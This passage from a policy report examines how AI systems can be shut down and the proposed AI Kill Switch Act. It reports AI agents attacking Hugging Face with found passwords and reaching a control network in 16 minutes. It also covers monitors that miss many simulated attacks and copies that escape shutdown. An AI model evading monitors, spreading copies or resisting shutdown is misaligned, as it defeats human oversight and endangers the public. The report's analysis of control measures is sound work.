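| Stopping a model's service | The developer | Minutes to hours | Every customer's work with that model |
| Halting a training run | The developer | Seconds to minutes | Little else, but the grid suddenly loses a large load |
| Revoking an agent's credentials | The organisation that issued them | Seconds to minutes | Other software that uses the same credentials |
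| Isolating a utility's control network | The utility | Minutes, with preparation | Remote maintenance and some exchange of data |
| Cutting a data centre's power | The owner, or the utility for the grid supply only | Seconds for the grid supply, possibly days for back-up power | All other work at the site |

### Stopping a model or a training run

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse every new request to it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this way in June 2026, within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and said that the company's other models would stay available. According to CEPA, the shutdown hurt people who defend computer networks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for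 selected government organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls completely.

If a utility's agent depends on an AI model that is shut down, the agent stops too, perhaps in the middle of a task. It might have taken one power line out of service but not yet reduced the flow on the line beside it. The utility therefore needs staff or ordinary software that can take over at any moment.

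Halting a training run is easier. The scheduling software can stop the job within seconds, and the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint. But the sudden drop in power demand can disturb the grid, so a developer with a few minutes to spare should reduce the load gradually. Halting training also doesn't stop a model that is already in use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so they could have carried on if OpenAI had halted only its training runs.

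### Cutting off a single agent

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has a product that can stop one request, one agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios. It then blocks the agent's credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys it needs to get into other systems. The company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can only be true of credentials the product controls. OpenAI's agents, for example, used Hugging Face passwords they had found on the internet, and Hugging Face had to cancel those passwords itself.

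Someone also has to notice the agent. Under the procedure OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, staff who receive an alert from its reasoning monitor must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default because staff must pause the agent even if they aren't sure what it is doing. But one model in Booz Allen's tests took only 16 minutes to get from the outer network to the control zone. OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait.

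An automatic shutdown works only if a monitor catches the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial, caught eight in every trial, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. If each attack went through all ten trials, the monitoring caught between 23% and 47% of all attempts. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

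### Isolating a utility's control network

A utility can separate its control network from its office network and the internet by changing firewall settings or unplugging cables. Relays and local controllers keep working, and operators can still send commands to substations if those commands don't travel through the disconnected part of the network.

Isolation should work particularly well against an AI agent. A PLC can't run a large model, so an agent inside a control network usually depends on a connection to a data centre. Cutting that connection stops the agent from responding to what the operators do next. But programs it has already left behind can keep running, and staff have to find and remove them.

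Isolating a network can also cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers in several states ran short of petrol before it restarted five days later. A power company is even less able to shut everything down, so it has to be able to run its grid while its network is isolated.

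### Why cutting the grid supply may not stop a data centre

A utility can open a breaker and end a data centre's grid supply almost immediately. The site then switches to its batteries and back-up generators, as in any power failure, and many sites store enough fuel for a day or more. A site with its own power station may be barely affected. The main exception is a training centre without batteries for its computing equipment, which would lose power.

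To stop the other sites, someone also has to switch off the batteries and generators, which normally requires the owner's cooperation or people inside the building. This is still worth preparing for, because a person could operate a mechanical switch without a password. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. But a large data centre may also serve hospitals, banks and the utility itself, which would lose their computing at the same moment. Disconnecting several large sites together could also disturb the grid, as the mass switch to back-up power did in Virginia.

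Shutting down one data centre may not stop the AI system either, because developers usually run a popular model in several data centres and send requests elsewhere when one fails. The developer can still stop all of these copies by command, but it cannot do this for a copy that an agent has placed on someone else's computer. If there are 20 unauthorised copies and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the probability that they find all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Any copy they miss may be able to make more.

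### The AI Kill Switch Act

No general US law requires developers to be able to shut their models down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would create this duty for some developers. The Department of Homeland Security would order a company to act, and the company would carry out the order. The government would have no means of its own to shut a model down, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

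The bill has two tests. The computing used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an AI processor rents for $2 an hour, $100 million would rent 20,000 processors for about 15 weeks. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

If "it" in the revenue test means a particular model, the test would temporarily exempt developers from the duties for their newest models, which people understand least. A model released in June 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the duties wouldn't apply to its developer until at least January 2028. The department could read the term as covering a whole family of models, or correct the problem when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days and then every year.

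Companies that meet both tests would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. The list does not mention training. The department would have to consider milder measures, such as reducing a model's computing power, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, and weigh the risk that a shutdown would itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

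Four kinds of "covered incident" would trigger the duty to report and the power to issue orders:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

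Only the second requires a minimum amount of harm. An agent that disobeyed its operator at a power station could therefore count before anyone lost power, which would give the department a chance to act early. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Fifteen days is far too long if officials need the report to decide whether to order a shutdown.

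Under Reps Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that an incident has occurred before issuing an emergency order, and the order must be proportionate. This power is narrower than the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) suggests when it describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". After an order, the company must preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, which the department must verify.

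A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so the higher fine would be about 18% of its daily revenue. The department could impose the fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In an emergency, a court order would probably matter more, and the bill lets the attorney general ask for one.

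The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

### Whether the act would cover the Hugging Face incident

Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as a direct response to recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

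The internal research model behind most of the activity had no outside customers and no revenue, so on a plain reading the bill would not cover it. There is a stronger case that the bill would cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, but only if the department counts revenue from earlier GPT models.

The incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the episode was part of a structured test. The department could reply that the test did not extend beyond the sandbox, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and its servers were not a controlled environment. Congress could settle this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment. Some exclusion makes sense, since developers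 would otherwise have to report every simulated escape they set up.

Even a perfectly drafted act would not have stopped the attack in time, because nobody in Washington would have known which company to send an order to. OpenAI discovered where the agents came from a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Attribution was also a central difficulty in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played the president's security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

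### Emergency powers over electricity

The government already has strong emergency powers over the grid, but Congress wrote them to keep electricity flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity during a shortage or other emergency. In January 2026 the Department of Energy used this power during a winter storm to let the Texas grid operator call on back-up generators at data centres. This made more power available to other customers without requiring the servers to stop.

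If an AI-enabled attack disabled power stations, the US energy secretary could use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to bring others into service. Using it to cut off a data centre because of what its computers were doing would require a very broad reading of the section. The secretary would have to argue that the power to direct deliveries of electricity includes the power to stop them, and that a misbehaving AI system is an electricity emergency.

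Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is more relevant. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy can order, without advance notice, emergency measures to protect or restore critical parts of the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The orders can bind NERC and the owners, operators and users of those parts of the grid. The secretary could plausibly order a utility to isolate its control network, or order a data centre to disconnect if it counts as a user.

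For a cyber incident, the definition requires a "malicious act" using electronic communication, or the imminent danger of one. This clearly covers a criminal who directs an AI agent against a utility, but it does not cover an agent that makes a serious mistake within its authority. Whether it covers a rogue agent is uncertain, since nobody intended harm and it is unclear whether software can act maliciously in the legal sense. The section also protects only the grid, so it would not cover an AI system that attacked banks from a data centre with a steady power supply.

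In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, a law on large electricity users that applies mainly to sites with a demand of at least 75 MW. Those that connect after 2025 must have arrangements that let the grid company cut their demand when the grid operator orders forced power cuts. Before ordering these cuts, the operator can tell sites with back-up generators to switch to them or reduce their demand.

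The law allows disconnection only during an electricity shortage, so it gives nobody the authority to disconnect a site because of a dangerous AI system. A site can also comply by switching to its own generators and keep all its computers running. The equipment could still be useful if Texas later passed a law for AI emergencies, though it would cut off only the grid supply.

### If an AI system has spread around the world

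Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered a far worse case for the research institute RAND, in which a rogue AI system has spread worldwide and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He examined three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice:

| Option | Feasibility | Collateral damage |
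|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | Highly uncertain | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the global internet | Formidable obstacles, and unlikely to work fully | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system | Speculative | The tools could themselves get out of control |

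Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective in such a case, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. For a threat to the power grid, the first option would do much of the damage its users hoped to prevent. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing up networks, but says the alternatives he excluded are likely to be critical. He is pessimistic about stopping a system that has already spread, but much smaller measures would have ended most of the incidents so far.

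### Arguments for and against a government shutdown power

The case for letting the government order a shutdown is clearest when a company can stop a dangerous model but refuses. The company would lose revenue and customers by shutting the model down, while much of the harm from waiting may fall on other people. Public officials also answer to Congress and the courts.

The June letter shows the need for a proper statute. The government acted quickly, but Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and argues that Congress should create a framework with meaningful standards if officials are going to switch models on and off. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes export control as "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Export control may also be unreliable. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that export law covers access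 to a running model, so a developer that challenged the next letter in court might win. Anthropic wants any power to block models to follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Opponents doubt that the government would act in time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, called timely action "very unlikely" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He said officials were far more likely to misuse the power. He also fears that companies would do only what the official standard requires instead of competing on safety. He is probably right that the government would be too slow to stop an attack that reaches a controller in 16 minutes. A government order could still help with an attack that lasts for days, as the one on Hugging Face did.

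A mistaken shutdown can cost a great deal, which is why milder measures matter. If an alarm is real with probability $p$, a shutdown would prevent a fraction $f$ of the harm $L$, and the shutdown itself costs $C$, then acting is worthwhile when

$$p\,f\,L > C.$$

Suppose the possible harm is $1 billion and a shutdown would prevent half of it. Pausing one agent at a cost of $10,000 is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is more than one in 50,000. Withdrawing a model from everyone at a cost of $100 million requires a chance of more than 20%. If copies are already running elsewhere, a shutdown prevents a smaller fraction of the harm, $f$, so the required chance is higher. A monitor can therefore reasonably pause individual agents without human approval, but a person should have better evidence before shutting down a whole service.

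Political misuse is harder to prevent. Rozenshtein reports that after the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's earlier decision to stop working with Anthropic. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). A company can't easily check whether it meets such a standard.

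The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies appeal an order and would require a report to Congress. But the bill sets no minimum harm for concealment, so an official who wanted a pretext might find one in a fairly trivial case. The order would have to be proportionate, which would limit what the official could do. The bill also leaves export law unchanged. The workaround that led to the June letter doesn't seem to match any of the four covered incidents, so an administration could respond to a similar one with another letter and avoid the bill's safeguards.

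Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The bill names the official responsible and lists the incidents that would qualify. It gives less detail on how a company would recognise a genuine order, and a forged one could cut millions of people off from a model.

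A switch built into hardware would be a more attractive target for attackers. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. These chips could stop copies of an AI system that its developer doesn't control, but only copies running on them, so the countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate. Slashdot's summary of a similar proposal says criminals could target such a switch. An attacker who blocked the licences could stop thousands of sites at once, including any that utilities rely on. The remote disconnection equipment in Texas carries a similar risk on a smaller scale, because an intruder who took control of it at several large sites could cause a sudden loss of demand without tampering with any AI model.
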